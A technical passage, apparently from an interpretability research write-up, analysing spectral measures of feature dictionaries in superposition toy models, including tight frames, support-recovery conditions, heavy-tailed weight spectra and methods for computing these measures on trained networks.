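Even if the eigenvalues also stop changing, the arrangement need not be a minimum of the loss. The matrix W = 0 satisfies all the conditions, because M has only one eigenspace and the gradient vanishes. But it is unstable when the features are independent and equally important and b is at its best value for W = 0, which is the mean of each feature. Φ is then a negative multiple of the identity, so gradient descent lengthens any small W. Symmetric tight frames need not be minima either. The eight corners of a cube satisfy the condition for mass to stop moving, but Elhage and colleagues found a different arrangement of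 eight features in trained models.

Proving stability would require showing that every small change to W and b increases the loss, apart from changes such as rotations that leave the output unchanged. Even then, the minimum might be only local. With five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to train each model several times and keep the run with the lowest loss, because gradient descent often settled on a worse arrangement.

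## What the spectral measure cannot distinguish

In a saturated dictionary, every feature lies in one eigenspace of F, so the features fall into groups, one for each eigenvalue. Features from different groups are perpendicular, so they never interfere. Features in the same group all have the same spectral measure, a single point at the group's eigenvalue, so the measures don't show how those features lie relative to each other. Dictionaries with identical measures can differ in which features overlap, in the signs of the overlaps, and in how many active features a ReLU network can distinguish.

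### Groups of localised features

Take the group C of features with eigenvalue λ, and let v be any vector in the space that they span. Features outside C are perpendicular to v, so only those in C contribute to Fv. Since Fv = λv,

Σ_{i in C} wᵢwᵢᵀ = λP

where P is the projection onto the span of the group. Each group is therefore a tight frame, meaning that its features crowd every direction in their span equally. For features of length 1, λ is simply the number of features per dimension.

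Ivanov and colleagues derive this grouping for toy models, but frame theorists already knew the algebra. *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem* (2021) studies the frame potential, which is the sum of all squared overlaps in a set of length-1 vectors. Turning one vector wᵢ slightly in a perpendicular direction u changes this sum at the rate 4u · Fwᵢ, which is zero for every such u exactly when wᵢ is an eigenvector of F. So every vector in the set is localised exactly when no small turn changes the sum to first order, and the vectors for each eigenvalue then form a tight frame.

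Such a set need not minimise the frame potential, which is the total squared overlap between its vectors. For n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the frame potential equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues add up to n. If n ≥ d, the frame potential is smallest when all d eigenvalues equal n/d, which leaves only one group. So if a trained model has equally long features in several groups with different eigenvalues, minimising total squared overlap does not explain the groups.

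In Ivanov and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors example, the triangle of hand-game features and the opposite pair of coin features are two such groups, with

F = 3/2 P_triangle + 2 P_pair

Each hand-game feature has its whole measure at 3/2 and D = 2/3, and each coin feature has its whole measure at 2 and D = 1/2. The total capacity is 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, the number of dimensions. Sorting the features by eigenvalue would recover the two games even if someone shuffled the five columns of W. The frame potential is 2 × (3/2)² + 2² = 8.5, slightly above the minimum of 25/3 for five vectors in three dimensions.

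Sorting works here only because 3/2 and 2 differ. Suppose a model represents two separate games of rock-paper-scissors by two triangles in perpendicular planes. Then F is 3/2 times the identity in four dimensions, and all six features have the same measure, so we cannot tell from F which features belong to which game.

The same F also arises from six features that don't form separate groups at all. For k from 0 to 5, let

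wₖ = ½ (1, (−1)ᵏ, √2 cos 60k°, √2 sin 60k°)

These vectors have length 1, and F is again 3/2 times the identity. But each feature has an overlap of 1/4 with four of the others and −1/2 with the fifth, so every feature interferes with every other.

Merged groups are likely in toy models. Elhage and colleagues found that equally important features come in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity. If all the features in a 30-dimensional model form such pairs and have equal length, F is a multiple of the identity. The whole activation space is then one eigenspace, so the spectral measures do not show which features are paired with each other.

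The Gram matrix does show which features belong to the same group. In a graph that links every pair of features with nonzero overlap, each connected piece is a group. Elhage and colleagues drew such graphs for their models. In a trained network few overlaps are exactly zero, so this method needs a threshold, and a few small overlaps above the threshold can join groups that hardly interfere.

### Different arrangements in one eigenspace

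Four features in a plane are enough to show how much the arrangement within an eigenspace can vary:

- Cross: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)
- Fan: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2

Each set consists of features along two pairs of perpendicular lines, and each pair of lines contributes the identity to F. Both sets therefore have F = 2I, and all eight features have their whole measure at 2 and D = 1/2. The Gram matrices are different:

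```
cross                    fan
  1   -1    0    0         1.00   0.00   0.71   0.71
 -1    1    0    0         0.00   1.00   0.71  -0.71
  0    0    1   -1         0.71   0.71   1.00   0.00
  0    0   -1    1         0.71  -0.71   0.00   1.00
```

In both sets, a feature's squared overlaps with the other features add up to 1. In the cross, all of this interference comes from one other feature, while in the fan it comes equally from two.

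In the toy model with b = 0, suppose one feature is active at a time, with strength 1. The cross produces no errors, because its only nonzero overlaps are negative and the ReLU removes them. In the fan, three of the four overlapping pairs have a positive overlap. Each of these three pairs causes a squared error of ½ when either of its features is active, so the errors over the four inputs total 3.

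Reversing some of the fan's vectors can reduce the error but not remove it. Each reversal changes the signs of two of the four nonzero overlaps, so the number of negative overlaps stays odd. At best, three are negative and one is positive, which leaves a total error of 1. The cross is therefore better for inputs with one active feature, whichever of the fan's vectors are reversed, even though the two sets have the same F, the same spectral measures and the same values of D.

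### Signs of the overlaps

As with set B, reversing a feature leaves F and all spectral measures unchanged but can change the error with a ReLU. In a triangle of length-1 features, all three overlaps are −1/2. Reversing one feature changes its two overlaps to +1/2 and leaves the third at −1/2.

With a linear read-out, the reversal does not change the size of the interference. With a ReLU and b = 0, the original triangle reconstructs any single active feature exactly, but after the reversal, the squared errors sum to 1 over the three inputs with one active feature of strength 1.

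A negative b can suppress the false readings, but it also lowers the correct ones. Elhage and colleagues observed that their models compensate by lengthening the feature vectors. The compensation cannot be exact for every strength, because b subtracts a fixed amount while a longer vector multiplies the strength by a fixed factor.

Splitting each feature's interference into two sums, one of its squared positive overlaps and one of its squared negative overlaps, keeps the sign information. F determines only the total of the two sums. For the reversed feature, all the interference moves from the negative sum to the positive one.

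### Nearly equal eigenvalues

The dictionaries above have exactly equal eigenvalues. After training, eigenvalues are often only nearly equal, and the scores for localisation then conflict. A feature midway between eigenvectors with eigenvalues 2 and 2.02 has a largest share of only 0.5, which indicates weak localisation, but a coefficient of variation of about 0.005, which indicates strong localisation. The coefficient of variation is the better measure for questions about capacity.

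During training, the shares can also change sharply while D barely changes. For example, suppose F is diag(2.02, 2) and one of the features has length 1 and points along the first axis. Turning this feature by 0.57 degrees makes the off-diagonal entries of F about 0.01 and rotates the eigenvectors by 22.5 degrees. The midway feature has not moved, but its largest share rises from 0.50 to 0.85, while its D only falls from 0.498 to 0.495. If the eigenvalues had been 3 and 2, the same change to F would have rotated the eigenvectors by only 0.57 degrees.

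The general rule comes from perturbation theory, and the formula for dEₑ/dt is its application to M. If F changes by a small symmetric matrix A, the projection onto eigenspace e changes, to first order, by

Σ_{f≠e} (PₑAP_f + P_fAPₑ) / (λₑ − λ_f)

Summing the projections for a cluster of neighbouring eigenvalues removes the small denominators. For two eigenspaces e and f in the cluster, the terms from Pₑ and P_f differ only in the sign of the denominator, so they cancel. The only gaps that remain are between eigenvalues inside the cluster and those outside it. The projection onto the whole cluster is therefore stable if the cluster is far from the other eigenvalues, even when its individual eigenvectors are unstable.

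This suggests a way to group eigenvalues. A study can first estimate how much F varies for reasons of no interest, for example by subtracting the frame operators from two late checkpoints of one training run. The largest singular value of the difference measures this variation, and no eigenvalue in the sorted list can have moved by more than that amount. The study can then cut the sorted list only at gaps several times larger than this value and add up each feature's shares within each cluster. Since the result depends on where the cuts fall, the study should report it for more than one choice of minimum gap.

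Some spectra have no suitable gaps. The eigenvalues 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, ..., 2.00 would form a single cluster under any tolerance above 0.01, although a feature split between 1.00 and 2.00 is clearly delocalised. For such spectra, shares describe a feature poorly however the eigenvalues are grouped, and the coefficient of variation and the slack are safer.

Merging eigenvalues can also join distinct groups. A triangle of length-1 features and an opposite pair of features with squared length 3/4 both have the eigenvalue 3/2. Their values of D still differ here, 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the pair, because the feature lengths differ.

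### Association schemes

Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a tight frame does not determine the geometry of a group, and they propose association schemes to identify that geometry. An association scheme sorts the pairs of points in a set into a few symmetric relations. For any two points in relation u, the number of third points in relation r to one and relation s to the other must depend only on r, s and u.

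For example, different corners of a cube can be related in three ways: sharing an edge, lying diagonally across a face, or lying opposite each other through the centre. Each corner has three neighbours of the first type, three of the second and one of the third. One can write each relation as a table with a 1 for every pair in that relation and a 0 elsewhere. Because of the regularity condition, these tables share a set of eigenspaces, called strata.

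According to Ivanov and colleagues' Theorem 4, a group of features is an instance of a scheme if and only if the eigenspaces of the group's Gram matrix coincide with the strata. "Coincide" is too strong, because the Gram matrix of a tight frame has at most two eigenvalues, λ and 0, and therefore at most two eigenspaces, while the scheme for the cube has four strata. Their proof uses a weaker condition, that the Gram matrix multiplies each stratum by a single number. This holds if and only if all pairs in the same relation have the same overlap.

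With this correction the theorem holds, but it requires more than the eigenvalues. For a group with eigenvalue λ, the Gram matrix is λE, where E is the projection onto the group's eigenspace in the n-dimensional space of feature strengths. Knowing λ and that eigenspace is therefore equivalent to knowing every overlap in the group. The scheme organises the information in the Gram matrix but doesn't recover it from F.

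The cube and the square antiprism make this concrete. Place eight features of length 1 at the corners of a cube, then turn its top face by 45 degrees to obtain a square antiprism. Both arrangements have F = 8/3 times the identity and D = 3/8 for every feature. Their Gram matrices have the same eigenvalues, 8/3 three times and 0 five times. The overlaps of one feature with the other seven are:

| Arrangement | Overlaps with the other features |
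|---|---|
| Cube | 1/3 (three times), −1/3 (three times), −1 (once) |
| Square antiprism | 1/3 (twice), 0.14 (twice), −1/3 (once), −0.80 (twice) |

With b = 0 and one active feature of strength 1, only the positive overlaps cause errors. Over the eight possible inputs, the squared errors add up to 2.67 for the cube and 2.08 for the antiprism. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' finding that trained models use the antiprism. They compare the models to the Thomson problem, the problem of how equal electric charges arrange themselves on a sphere. For eight charges, the solution is also a square antiprism.

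Ivanov and colleagues make a related claim that a tight frame of d + 1 features in d dimensions must be a simplex, the family of shapes that includes the opposite pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron. For features of length 1, this is true only up to sign. The Gram matrix M has one zero eigenvalue, with unit eigenvector u, so M = λ(I − uuᵀ) with λ = (d + 1)/d. Every diagonal entry of M must be 1, so every entry of u is ±1/√(d + 1). The overlaps are therefore all 1/d in size, but they are all negative only if the entries of u have the same sign. For example, a triangle with one feature reversed is a tight frame of three features in two dimensions but not a simplex. The formal corollary in *Spectral Superposition* avoids this mistake by requiring that the vector of all ones has eigenvalue zero.

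Schemes are also hard to apply to trained models. Someone has to match each feature to a point of the scheme, or sort pairs of features into relations by their overlaps, which are only approximately equal in a trained model. A scheme requires all features in a group to have the same length. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features more or less sparse than the others, the regular pentagon stretched. The stretched pentagon does not exactly fit any scheme that gives its sides equal overlaps.

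### Conditions for recovering the active features

How much these differences matter depends on what the network has to do with its features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove theorems about one such task, which they call support recovery. In their version of the toy model, each feature is either inactive or active with strength 1, and the dictionary succeeds on an input if ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is positive for exactly the active features. This is easier than reconstructing strengths, and the theorems apply to a given W and a suitable b without addressing whether training finds them.

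Their first theorem assumes that each feature is active independently with probability p. They choose b so that the value for feature i before the ReLU is

|wᵢ|²(xᵢ − ½) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)(xⱼ − p)

The first term is half the feature's squared length, with a plus sign if the feature is active and a minus sign if it isn't. The network thus classifies the feature correctly if the sum, which is the interference, is smaller in size than ½|wᵢ|². The sum has mean zero and variance

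p(1 − p) Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² = p(1 − p)|wᵢ|²(κᵢ − |wᵢ|²)

where κᵢ is the mean of the feature's spectral measure. For features of length 1, the variance is p(1 − p)(1/Dᵢ − 1). The spectral measure and the sparsity therefore determine the typical size of the interference in this model.

They don't determine how often the interference is unusually large, since a single large overlap can cause an error whenever one particular feature is active. The theorem therefore also involves the largest overlap in size between any two features, c, known as the coherence of the dictionary. Let s be the smallest squared length of any feature and λ_max the largest eigenvalue of F. With probability at least 1 − η, the network classifies all n features correctly if

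p ≤ (1/λ_max) × (s / (8 log(2n/η)) − c/6)

For a tight frame of unit-length features, λ_max is n/d. If c is much smaller than 1/log n, the condition allows the expected number of active features, pn, to grow in proportion to d/log n.

The theorem's condition is hard to meet at realistic sizes. With 50,000 features in 4,000 dimensions and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem would allow 21 active features on average if the dictionary were tight and had the smallest coherence that the general lower bound permits, about 0.015. If the coherence exceeds 0.047, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. Random vectors of this number and dimension have a coherence of about 0.1. Random dictionaries may still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

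Under a stricter version of the condition, doubling the output also gives each feature's strength to within a chosen error a. For length-1 features, the stricter version replaces s with a² and c/6 with ac/6. In the same example, requiring an error of at most ½ for every feature reduces the permitted average number of active features from 21 to about 3.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also ask for the largest k such that the network succeeds on every input with at most k active features, and they obtain an exact criterion. For each feature i, the criterion adds the k largest positive overlaps to the absolute values of the k − 1 most negative overlaps, counting any missing overlaps as zero. Some b works for all these inputs if and only if this sum is less than |wᵢ|² for every feature i.

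The two parts correspond to two kinds of mistake. If feature i is inactive, the k features with the largest positive overlaps can together produce a false reading. If it is active, at most k − 1 others are active with it, and those with the most negative overlaps can cancel its signal. A value of bᵢ can prevent both mistakes only if the feature's highest reading when inactive is below its lowest reading when active.

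This criterion separates dictionaries with identical spectral measures:

| Dictionary of length-1 features | Eigenvalue | D | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3/2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Triangle with one feature reversed | 3/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Two perpendicular triangles | 3/2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Six features in four dimensions that all overlap | 3/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 25 perpendicular opposite pairs | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
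| 50 equiangular features in 25 dimensions | 2 | 1/2 | 3 |

For the six overlapping features, k = 2 fails because two active features can give an inactive one a reading of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. An active feature also has a reading of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 when the feature opposite it is active, so no threshold separates active features from inactive ones.

The last row is an equiangular tight frame, a tight frame of length-1 vectors whose overlaps all have the same size. Each feature has 49 overlaps of size 1/7, so their squares add up to 1. For a feature in an opposite pair, the squares also add up to 1, but the whole sum comes from a single overlap of −1. Elhage and colleagues noted that interference and coherence are different norms of the same list of overlaps. D depends on the sum of the squares, while coherence is the largest absolute value. For 50 features of length 1 with D = 1/2, coherence can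 range from 1/7, as in the equiangular frame, to 1, as in the opposite pairs.

Signs have a limited effect on the largest k. Let k′ be the largest number for which the k′ − 1 largest overlaps of each feature, ignoring signs, add up to less than its squared length. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that k is at most k′ and at least k′/2, rounded down. If no overlap is positive, k equals k′. For real equiangular tight frames with more than d + 1 features, k is always k′/2, rounded down, where

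k′ = √(d(n − 1)/(n − d)), rounded up

This value is 1/c, rounded up, and grows like √d when n is much larger than d. The value of k is lower because positive and negative overlaps are fairly balanced for all but at most one feature, so both kinds of mistake can occur.

They show that for dictionaries with independent standard Gaussian entries and n ≥ d ≥ 100, k′ lies between ½√(d/log(40n²)), rounded down, and 1.5√(5d), rounded up, with probability at least 90%. With 50,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, the range is 6 to 213. The theorem therefore guarantees only that such a dictionary can handle every combination of three active features.

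Most inputs are easier than the worst one. In an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a network with an equiangular tight frame of 50 features in 25 dimensions correctly identifies six active features, twice the number it can handle in every case. For the 25 opposite pairs, k = 2 fails only when the two active features are opposites, which is true of one in 49 possible pairs.

The equiangular frame is not better for every purpose. Opposite pairs reproduce the strength of a single active feature exactly with b = 0, whereas the equiangular frame gives false positive readings unless a negative b suppresses them. This favours opposite pairs under Elhage and colleagues' loss when most inputs have at most one active feature. If two opposite features never occur together, their overlap of −1 does no harm. Checking this requires data on how often the features are active together, not just the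 weights.

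## What has been measured in trained weights

So far, the evidence that training localises features comes from toy models. For larger networks, Ivanov and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that heavy-tailed weight spectra suggest localisation, but that it is "not yet directly measured". Other researchers have measured whether eigenvectors in trained layers concentrate on few neurons. This is also called localisation, but it is different from features concentrating on few eigenspaces.

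### Two meanings of localisation

Both meanings come from one table. Let uₑ be a length-1 eigenvector of the Gram matrix M with eigenvalue λₑ, let vₑ be the matching eigenvector of F, and suppose for now that no positive eigenvalue repeats. The table has a row for each feature and a column for each positive eigenvalue, with the entries

λₑuₑ(i)² = (vₑ · wᵢ)²

Row i adds up to |wᵢ|² and column e adds up to λₑ. For set B, the table is:

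| Feature | Eigenvalue 2 | Eigenvalue 1 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Column total | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Dividing a row by its total gives that feature's spectral measure, pᵢₑ = λₑuₑ(i)²/|wᵢ|². Dividing a column by its total gives the squared entries of uₑ, which show how the eigenvector is distributed over the features.

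The usual score for an eigenvector is the inverse participation ratio (IPR), the sum of the fourth powers of its entries. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) gives the IPR as of order 1/N for an eigenvector spread evenly over N entries, and of order 1 if most of the weight lies on a few entries. The reciprocal of the IPR is an effective number of entries. In set B, the eigenvector for eigenvalue 2 has squared entries 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so its IPR is 3/8 and its effective number of features is about 2.7.

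Every feature can be localised at a single eigenvalue even when the eigenvector is spread over all the features. For example, k features of length 1 on a single line, pointing either way, form a tight frame for that line, and every feature has its whole measure at the eigenvalue k. The corresponding eigenvector of M has entries ±1/√k, so it spreads evenly over all k features. In larger tight frames, too, every feature is localised, while the eigenvectors may involve all the features.

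For the opposite case, take K + 1 perpendicular directions of length 1, called g, x₁, …, x_K, and the 2K features

(g + xₖ)/√2 and (g − xₖ)/√2

F has eigenvalue K along g and eigenvalue 1 along each xₖ. The eigenvector of M that matches xₖ involves only two features, so K of the K + 1 eigenvectors are as concentrated as those of opposite pairs. But no feature is localised when K is greater than 1, because each feature has half its squared length in the eigenspace with eigenvalue K and half in the eigenspace with eigenvalue 1.

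The eigenvalue 1 repeats in this example, so a computer may return eigenvectors that each involve every pair. *The different localisation properties of the eigenmodes of the Laplacian* (2026) reports the same problem in random graphs, where the software returned combinations of the expected two-node eigenvectors. These combinations had much larger participation ratios. Spectral measures avoid the problem because they add up the shares within an eigenspace.

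Some papers use "localisation" for concentration in other objects. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025), a neuron is localised if its weight vector has few large entries, as when it responds to a small patch of an image. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) tracks the IPR of eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The entries of these eigenvectors correspond to individual parameters, and their IPR varied little during training even when the eigenvectors mixed strongly. Neither quantity measures how a feature divides its length among the eigenspaces of F.

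### Heavy tails and Anderson localisation

In a regular crystal, an electron's wave can spread through the whole material, but random impurities can confine it to a small region, an effect called Anderson localisation. Martin and Mahoney, who developed the theory of heavy-tailed weight spectra, described trained layers as "reminiscent of strongly-correlated disordered systems" (quoted in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, 2025). Ivanov and colleagues go further and treat the heavy tails in trained networks as a surface sign of Anderson localisation. They associate the spectra of ordinary random matrices with spread-out eigenvectors and power-law spectra with localised ones.

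This analogy cannot be confirmed from the eigenvalues alone. Multiplying W by a random orthogonal matrix Q preserves every eigenvalue of M, however heavy the tail, but makes the eigenvectors random, so they spread over all n features. Conversely, a diagonal W can have any singular values, including those typical of a random matrix, while each eigenvector of M lies on a single feature.

In some models, large eigenvalues have localised eigenvectors because one matrix entry is unusually large. *On the top eigenvalue of heavy-tailed random matrices* studies a large symmetric random matrix with one such entry, S, in row α and column β, scaled so that the other eigenvalues end at 2. If S is greater than 1, an eigenvalue separates from the rest, and its eigenvector concentrates on coordinates α and β. Solving the equations gives an eigenvalue of S + 1/S, with the two coordinates together holding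 a share of 1 − 1/S² of the eigenvector's squared length. For S = 2, the eigenvalue is 2.5 and the share is 75%. If S is below 1, no such eigenvector exists.

Hubs in a sparse network have a similar effect. *Eigenvalue spectral tails and localization properties of asymmetric networks* (2025) finds that the eigenvalues in the tail belong to highly connected nodes and derives the IPR of their eigenvectors. If all connections are symmetric, the IPR is 1/4 to leading order, because half of the squared length lies on the hub and the rest is spread thinly over its many neighbours. *Banded non-Hermitian random matrices, neural networks, and eigenvalue degeneracies* (2026) studies networks whose units connect only to nearby units, and finds that all eigenvectors are localised when the connections have no directional bias.

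Neurons in a fully connected layer have no spatial arrangement, and the heavy tail of the layer's spectrum need not come from a few huge weights. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes a family of spectra that ranges from the Marchenko–Pastur law, the standard distribution for matrices with independent random entries, to heavy-tailed distributions, without requiring the matrix entries to be heavy-tailed. Wilson and colleagues define such a family by the joint distribution of its eigenvalues, which does not by itself favour localised eigenvectors. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) instead derives heavy tails from how gradient descent changes the singular values during training.

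For a dictionary, a short calculation even points against the analogy. No share can exceed 1, so

uₑ(i)² ≤ |wᵢ|²/λₑ

The IPR of an eigenvector is at most its largest squared entry. If all features have length 1, an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ therefore has an IPR of at most 1/λ and involves at least λ features. For example, an eigenvector with eigenvalue 500 involves at least 500 features. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue can be concentrated on a few features only if those features have very long vectors, like the single large entry in the random-matrix example.

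This does not rule out localised features, since the k features on one line are fully localised even though their eigenvector is fully spread. But it means that evidence of Anderson localisation in the eigenvectors would not establish the localisation that Ivanov and colleagues' theory requires.

### Eigenvectors of trained image networks

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) made the most direct measurements in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*. They trained fully connected networks and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and also analysed the larger pretrained image networks AlexNet and VGG. Their null hypothesis was that the weights are still random after training.

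One test uses the gaps between neighbouring singular values, which physicists also use to diagnose Anderson localisation. Very small gaps are common if the eigenvectors are localised in different places, because their eigenvalues then hardly influence each other. Small gaps are rare if the eigenvectors spread over the whole system, because neighbouring eigenvalues then repel each other. The parameter β is 0 for independent eigenvalues and 1 for the repulsion found in ordinary random matrices.

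In 22 tests covering layers of eight networks, Thamm and colleagues estimated β between 0.79 and 1.04. They could not reject the random-matrix distribution at the 5% level in any test, and the smallest p-value was 0.16. By the physicists' criterion, most of the spectrum therefore looks delocalised. However, the tests use only the gaps between eigenvalues, and the few largest eigenvalues have little influence on the result.

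Thamm and colleagues also tested the eigenvectors. For each layer they used the smaller of the two matrices VᵀV and VVᵀ, where V is the weight matrix, so each eigenvector has one entry per neuron on the layer's narrower side. For a random matrix with m neurons on that side, the entries follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√m. They compared the entries of each eigenvector with this distribution, averaged the p-values over 15 neighbouring eigenvectors, and calculated each eigenvector's inverse participation ratio (IPR).

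The tests did not reject randomness for most eigenvectors in the fully connected layers of the CIFAR-10 networks, AlexNet and VGG19. Only the eigenvectors with the largest singular values deviated clearly, and their IPRs were also higher than those of random vectors. In a convolutional layer, eigenvectors at both ends of the spectrum deviated, but the matrix had a rank of only 300, which makes the result less reliable. The paper plots the IPRs but does not state how many neurons the leading eigenvectors occupy.

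These results give the analogy limited support, because the largest singular values have somewhat more concentrated eigenvectors. But Thamm and colleagues also questioned whether the spectra have power-law tails. They rejected a power law in six of eight cases. One of the other two was a layer of VGG19 with a p-value of 0.059, and a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted this layer better.

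Their finding also has a consequence for spectral measures, if we treat the columns of a layer's weight matrix as its features. The squared entries of a random eigenvector average 1/n, and the fourth powers average 3/n². If no single eigenvalue dominates, the squared shares of a typical feature therefore add up to about

3 Σλₖ² / (Σλₖ)²

so the feature effectively occupies one third as many eigenspaces as the participation ratio of the spectrum. A random 512 × 512 layer has a participation ratio of about 256, and each column occupies about 85 eigenspaces. If most eigenvectors in the trained layers are as random as the tests suggest, their columns should be widely delocalised too. This is an inference, since Thamm and colleagues did not compute the shares, and a column of weights need not be a feature in the interpretive sense.

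A layer can pass a randomness test and still have learned something useful. Thamm and colleagues rescaled a network's output and loss so that it could learn with very small changes to its weights, which is called lazy learning. The lazy network reached 50.4% test accuracy, against 55.2% with ordinary training, and all its eigenvectors looked random. Returning its second hidden layer to the initial weights lowered the accuracy to 42.3%, so training had improved that layer, but the change was too small to see beside the random initial weights. Thamm and colleagues therefore recommend analysing the difference between the final and initial weights, which in their networks consisted of random noise and a low-rank part.

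### Singular vectors of language models

The same group later analysed the language models BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B in *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024). They compared each right singular vector of a weight matrix with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the layer's input activations and recorded the largest overlap, rather than testing whether singular vectors concentrate on few neurons.

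In block 10 of BERT, the matrix that expands the activations inside the feed-forward layer has singular values both above and below the Marchenko–Pastur range. The singular vectors for these values each overlap by more than 0.5 with some eigenvector of the covariance, whereas a random vector's best overlap in 768 dimensions would be about 0.12. Overlaps are much smaller for singular values inside the range. The query matrix in block 10 of Llama has a few large outliers with high overlap, while the attention-output matrix in block 10 of Pythia stays within the range and shows almost no overlap.

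Staats and colleagues tested which singular values matter to a model's performance by sorting those of each matrix by size into ten equal groups and setting one group to zero at a time. In Pythia, removing the largest tenth damaged predictions most. But in the two feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle. In BERT, removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning on a question-answering task made little difference, but removing it afterwards sharply lowered accuracy.

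Of the localisation scores κᵢ, the coefficient of variation and the slack, only the slack responds strongly to a small share at a very small eigenvalue. An analysis that reports only κᵢ or D could therefore miss a part of the spectrum that the model depends on.

Staats and colleagues did not report IPRs or divide individual features among eigenspaces. A singular vector can closely match a direction in the data and still involve every neuron. Their study and that of Thamm and colleagues therefore do not settle whether the features of a language model are localised, a question Ivanov and colleagues raised in February 2026.

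### Choosing and preparing a dictionary

Answering it requires a dictionary W, and each of the obvious candidates needs some preparation.

Many models multiply each coordinate of the final activation by a learned factor just before the unembedding matrix. The token scores depend on both the factors and the matrix, so the token vectors should include these factors. Adding the same vector to every token vector changes all scores equally, which leaves the model's probabilities the same but changes F. The eigenvalues of F therefore partly reflect a component that has no effect on the predictions. Subtracting the average token vector from every token vector removes this component.

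Each hidden neuron in a feed-forward layer has a vector of output weights that it adds to the layer's output. The rescaling that leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged also works on individual neurons, so the lengths of these vectors mean little unless considered alongside how strongly each neuron typically activates.

SAE decoder vectors are usually scaled to length 1, so a feature's typical strength is recorded in its coefficients. With equal lengths, a rare, weak feature influences F as much as a common, strong one. Researchers can instead multiply each vector by the typical size of its coefficient. The two choices suit different questions and can give different spectral measures.

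A direction that all features share can dominate the results even if it accounts for little of their length. Suppose that 50,000 features of length 1 in 4,000 dimensions all have a component of 0.2 along one direction and are otherwise evenly spread. The common direction holds only 4% of each feature's squared length, but its eigenvalue is 50,000 × 0.04 = 2,000, while the other eigenvalues are about 12. The mean eigenvalue of a feature is then

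0.04 × 2,000 + 0.96 × 12 ≈ 92

and D is about 0.011. Without the common component, D would be 0.08. In the example with g and xₖ, subtracting the average vector leaves opposite pairs, so delocalised features become fully localised.

Subtracting the common direction from token vectors is justified because it does not change the probabilities. But in an SAE or a feed-forward layer, the common direction may affect later computation, so a study should report results with and without it.

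### Computing the measures

The direct method forms F, finds its eigenvectors and takes the dot product of each with every feature. Forming F takes about nd² multiplications, and decomposing it takes a small multiple of d³. For n = 50,000 features in d = 4,000 dimensions, nd² is 8 × 10¹¹ and d³ is 6.4 × 10¹⁰, which an ordinary computer can handle. The dot products take another nd² multiplications and produce a table of 200 million entries, or 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. The Gram matrix would have 2.5 billion entries, and decomposing it would take more than 10¹⁴ multiplications. Since F is a sum over features, one can build it from a few thousand features at a time without holding the whole dictionary in memory.

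Small eigenvalues are hard to compute accurately because each eigenvalue is the square of a singular value of W. If a singular value is 10,000 times smaller than the largest, its eigenvalue is 100 million times smaller, and 32-bit floats cannot reliably resolve that ratio. Using 64-bit floats or computing the singular value decomposition of W directly avoids the problem.

If d is too large for a full decomposition, or if only a few features matter, the Lanczos method can approximate each feature's spectral measure separately. It relies on the fact, which Ivanov and colleagues use in their proofs, that the vectors wᵢ, Fwᵢ, F²wᵢ and so on span the same space as the pieces Pₑwᵢ. The method turns these vectors into perpendicular ones, q₁, q₂, …, starting with wᵢ scaled to length 1. Each step multiplies the latest vector by F and removes the parts along the vectors already found. Computing this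 product as W(Wᵀq) avoids forming F.

After k steps, the products qₐ · Fq_b form a k × k matrix. Its eigenvalues are the points of a measure that approximates μᵢ, and the squared first entries of its unit eigenvectors are the weights. The two measures have the same first 2k − 1 moments.

Take (1, 1)/√2 from set B. The first product is q₁ · Fq₁ = 1.5, so one step places the whole measure at its mean. Removing 1.5q₁ from Fq₁ leaves (0.5, −0.5)/√2, whose length of 0.5 is the standard deviation of the measure. Scaling it to length 1 gives q₂ = (1, −1)/√2, and the small matrix is

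```
1.5  0.5
0.5  1.5
```

It has the eigenvalues 2 and 1, each with a weight of one half, which is the exact spectral measure. For a localised feature, nothing remains after the first step, so the method stops. For a feature that spreads over thousands of eigenspaces, a few dozen steps give only a coarse outline of the measure. Rounding errors also leave the later vectors not quite perpendicular, which can produce duplicate eigenvalues unless the program corrects them.

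### Null models

The results need a baseline, because even random features have some concentration. Two null models are useful, and each preserves a different property of the dictionary.

The first keeps the length of every feature and draws its direction at random. If T is the sum of all squared lengths, a feature then has approximately

D = |wᵢ|² / (|wᵢ|² + (T − |wᵢ|²)/d)

Comparing a trained dictionary with this model shows whether the dictionary's directions differ from random ones. Because using random directions also changes the eigenvalues, the comparison doesn't show whether the difference lies in the eigenvalues or in how individual features are arranged.

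The second null model is WQ, where Q is a random orthogonal n × n matrix. It keeps F but mixes the features. For large dictionaries there is no need to construct Q. If G is a d × n matrix of independent standard normal numbers,

F^(1/2) (GGᵀ)^(−1/2) G

has the same distribution as WQ and takes only on the order of nd² multiplications.

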